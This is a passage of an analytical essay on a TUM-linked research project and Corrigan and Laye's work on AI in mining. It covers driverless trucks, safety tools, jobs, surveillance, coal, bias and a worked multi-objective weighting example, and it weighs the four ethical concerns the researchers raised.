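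The team planned to write guidelines for the responsible use of AI in supplying raw materials. Its outside partners were a water research centre at the University of Texas at Austin and the Responsible AI Lab at KNUST, the Ghanaian university of Kponyo, who co-founded RAIN-Africa with Corrigan. In TUM's undated note *Mining towards renewable energies*, the researchers report that they had collected data in Ghana, Zambia and Indonesia. Colleagues were also building an AI platform to work out what the various parties wanted from a mine. IEAI's list of the project's results includes two papers but no platform, data or guidelines.

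Corrigan and Laye's research brief *The Use of AI in the Mining Industry* (December 2022) surveyed how mines use AI and set out four ethical concerns. Corrigan and Ikonnikova then published *A review of the use of AI in the mining industry* (2024) in the journal *The Extractive Industries and Society*. The review's abstract repeats much of the brief's opening and describes a similar survey. The main addition is a "way forward" through multi-objective optimization, which the brief had only called "potentially useful". The abstract also mentions both national and global sustainability goals. These can conflict, since a copper mine may help the world build electric cars but pollute rivers in the country where it operates.

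### What AI does in a mine

In exploration, a model learns from data on ground that geologists have already drilled, then looks for similar patterns in data from undrilled ground to suggest where to drill next. One of the brief's examples is GoldSpot, which announced a high-grade gold find at the Beaufor deposit in Quebec in 2021, according to Stoddard's *From community relations to dust control, AI is set to transform mining*. Investment has continued since then, and Madlangbayan and Thorne (2025) reported that the start-up KoBold Metals had raised $537 million, partly to develop a copper mine in Zambia. Such cases don't show how much the AI contributed, because companies advertise their finds more than their dry holes and GoldSpot combined its models with ordinary geology.

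Safety tools monitor mines for dangerous gas, dust and radiation. A robot can enter a tunnel before people do, and a system that detects methane could sound an alarm and redirect the ventilation. In 2022, Corrigan and Laye described these robots and ventilation systems as still in development. Machines are also taking over work with explosives. CiDi, a Chinese maker of driverless mining trucks, expected to introduce equipment for transporting explosives in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026).

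Driverless haulage has grown fastest. The brief reports that driverless trucks cut operating costs by 15% because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. That figure comes from an old source, dated 2017 in the brief's text and 2019 in its reference list. Miners now typically cite productivity gains of 10% to 30%, according to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*.

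The number of driverless haul trucks rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 in July 2025. At that time, Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The count had already reached 5,684 by July 2026, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), although this includes trucks that can run without a driver but may not yet do so. Mines suit the technology because the company controls the roads, the routes repeat and the public is kept out. About 90% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks in Western Australia are autonomous, compared with only about 10% of mining trucks in China.

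The safety case for these trucks is plausible but still rests partly on modelling. Singh (2026), in *Autonomous Mining Equipment*, describes a simulation based on American accident records in which the probability of a collision during the morning shift was 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with a fully autonomous fleet, about a twelfth as high. The result depends on assumed failure rates for the autonomous trucks, which nobody has confirmed in the field.

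In ore processing, sensors can pick out waste rock by its colour or its response to X-rays. Removing this waste before crushing and grinding, which use more energy than any other step, saves power. AI can also help run the plant. In 2023, BHP and Microsoft introduced a system at the Escondida copper mine in Chile that recommends settings to the operators, who make the adjustments.

Corrigan and Laye also wanted governments to use AI to monitor mining companies. Software could search satellite images for illegal mines, detect pollution and help plan how to restore land. In 2025, Madlangbayan and Thorne were still writing about what such monitoring could enable, and they named no government that does it. Unlike the EITI's reports, satellite images don't depend on what companies choose to disclose, but officials can ignore both.

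### Jobs and surveillance

The brief's first ethical concern is the autonomy of workers and nearby communities. Driverless trucks protect drivers from collisions but may also eliminate their jobs. Corrigan and Laye therefore suggest tools that enhance workers instead of replacing them, or that keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the system does.

This advice suits the operators at Escondida better than truck drivers. The 15% saving in the brief comes from doing without people who need breaks. CiDi says one person can remotely monitor around 100 of its trucks. This keeps a human in the loop, but 100 ordinary trucks would need 100 drivers on every shift.

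A commentary from the University of Cape Town (2024) proposes a firmer remedy, in which governments would refuse mining licences to companies whose social impact plans don't include retraining for certain groups of affected employees. This would give workers something they can enforce, but retrained drivers would still need jobs, and the commentary acknowledges that much depends on political will.

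Surveillance tools raise a different problem because their purpose can change even when they work as designed. A company might install facial recognition to keep trespassers away from explosives and later use it to see which employees attend a union meeting. Corrigan and Laye warn that such systems could spread beyond their narrow original uses, and they ask designers to build in protections for privacy and human rights.

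A South African project shows that the same tool can have both good and bad uses. Stoddard reports that researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand were developing a chatbot that residents could use to report problems such as contaminated water. The mining company would see "hot spots" on a map and could address the complaints before a protest began. Ahsan Mahboob, the project's lead researcher, said one aim was to make companies accountable for their environmental impacts. But a company could also use the map to decide where to send security guards. Rules about who may see the reports, and for what purpose, probably matter more than the chatbot's design.

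### Who gains

The second concern is how the benefits are shared between companies and between countries. Large international firms can afford the equipment and specialists, while smaller ones may fall behind. Similarly, if only the governments of rich countries can pay for AI that detects pollution, the technology could worsen the resource curse in the places that most need better oversight.

The evidence on companies mostly supports this. Madlangbayan and Thorne also found that large producers have an advantage, though they expected costs to fall as these firms expand their use of AI. They cited KoBold as a smaller company that had succeeded, but KoBold raised half a billion dollars, which few small miners can do.

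China has an estimated 56% of the world's autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled mining equipment, followed by Australia with 21%, Canada with 7%, Chile with 5% and Brazil with 1.4%. The division between countries is therefore not simply between rich and poor, though none of these five is in Africa. The figures cover companies' machines, however, and are little indication of whether governments can monitor them.

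The most important point about benefits in Corrigan and Laye's brief is that AI can also help fossil fuels. AI that makes copper cheaper to mine may speed up the move to clean energy, but the same trucks and software can make coal cheaper too. Cheaper coal can compete with wind and solar power for longer, which would delay the transition that Corrigan and Laye hope AI will accelerate.

Much of the growth since then has been in coal. In July 2025, China's Baishihu coal mine had 420 autonomous trucks, more than the 360 that BHP had in total. A year later, the three largest fleets all belonged to Chinese energy companies. This doesn't prove that China burned more coal as a result, because a mine can produce the same amount at lower cost and keep the difference as profit. But the concern is much less hypothetical than it was in 2022. The brief recommends thinking about how and where companies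 use these tools, but a coal company that does so will still want to produce coal more cheaply. Only a limit or price on mining or emissions would change its calculation.

### Whose goals count

The third concern is bias, which can arise when a region supplied little of a system's training data. Corrigan and Laye give the example of facial recognition that is less accurate for people in sub-Saharan Africa, and note that environmental and community data may also be scarce or unreliable in some mining regions. Suppose a model were trained to classify land using Canadian satellite images. It might label a Zambian family's fallow field as unused, and a planner might then put a waste heap on it. A local farmer could easily correct the mistake, which is a good argument for the brief's main remedy, involving local people.

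Better data can't settle which goals matter most. Multi-objective optimization makes that choice explicit. In its simplest form, a planner scores each plan from 0 to 1 on every goal, with higher scores for better results, and combines the scores:

total = (profit weight × profit) + (environment weight × environment) + (community weight × community)

The weights add up to 1. In an invented example, a company compares two plans for a mine. Plan A is quick and cheap. Plan B costs more but protects the river and employs more local people.

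| | Profit | Environment | Community | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Plan A ranks higher with the first set of weights and plan B with the second, although nothing about the mine has changed. If the environment and the community get equal weight, plan A ranks higher when the weight on profit is above 0.5, plan B ranks higher when it is below 0.5, and the two tie at 0.5.

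Before anyone chooses the weights, AI can search thousands of possible plans and discard any that scores lower than another plan on every goal. It would discard a plan C with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, since B scores higher on all three goals. But A and B would both remain, and AI can't choose between them without a judgment about what profit is worth compared with a clean river.

Corrigan and Laye recognise this. They ask whether the environment or cultural land use should come before community development, who is accountable for that ranking and how anyone can justify the trade-offs. They leave these questions to the people who design and use the tools. This is a weakness, because the user will usually be the mining company, which could give profit a weight of 0.6 and then present plan A as the computer's answer.

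The project's planned platform would have helped in part by finding out what the parties want. Suppose the company would give profit a weight of 0.7 and the nearest village would give it 0.2, with both splitting the rest equally between the other goals. A simple average gives profit a weight of 0.45, so plan B wins. If the company's view counts twice as much as the village's because it is paying for the mine, profit gets about 0.53 and plan A wins. After asking everyone how much each goal matters, the parties would therefore still have to settle how much each person's opinion counts.

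A weighted total also lets a high score on one goal offset a terrible score on another. With enough weight on profit, a plan that poisons the village's water can still come first. A government could prevent this with a minimum standard. If every plan had to score at least 0.5 on the environment, plan A would be excluded whatever the weights. Someone has to choose that minimum too, but a public authority can do so openly and answer for it, which is harder to expect of a company's software team.

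### Explanation and consent

The last of the four concerns is explainability and community acceptance. A mine can't move away from its neighbours, so Corrigan and Laye want companies to explain what their AI systems do and obtain "real consent" for their use. They also expect this to improve the systems, because people who understand a tool will be more willing to engage with it and provide accurate data. This seems plausible, but the brief cites no evidence for it.

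Explaining the choice of weights would be especially useful. A company could tell the village that plan A won because profit had a weight of 0.6, and that it would have lost if the weight had been below 0.5. Residents could then dispute the weight without having to understand the software.

Corrigan and Laye are less convincing when they suggest in the brief that openness can ease workers' fear of losing their jobs. If the company does plan to replace its drivers, a clear explanation will confirm the fear. They also write about both obtaining consent and gaining acceptance, which are different aims. A company that wants acceptance can keep explaining until the objections stop, but consent means that the community can refuse, and Corrigan and Laye don't say what should happen if it does.

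Involving local people is therefore a good way to fill in missing data and can partly reduce mistrust, but it doesn't determine who sets the weights. That would take a rule giving some body the authority to set them and to reject a plan. The EITI's oversight groups might be a model, if governments can't fill them with their supporters.

Neither paper seems to have drawn published criticism. Osei et al. (2025) later reviewed a related topic, the barriers to people and intelligent machines working together, in *Human-machine Collaboration in Mining*, which appeared in the same journal as Corrigan and Ikonnikova's paper. In the mining press, Stoddard quoted the 2022 brief twice, both times from its account of what AI can do rather than from its four concerns. He took the passage on multi-objective optimization as a sign that AI could assist the industry's risk analysts, and might eventually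 replace them.
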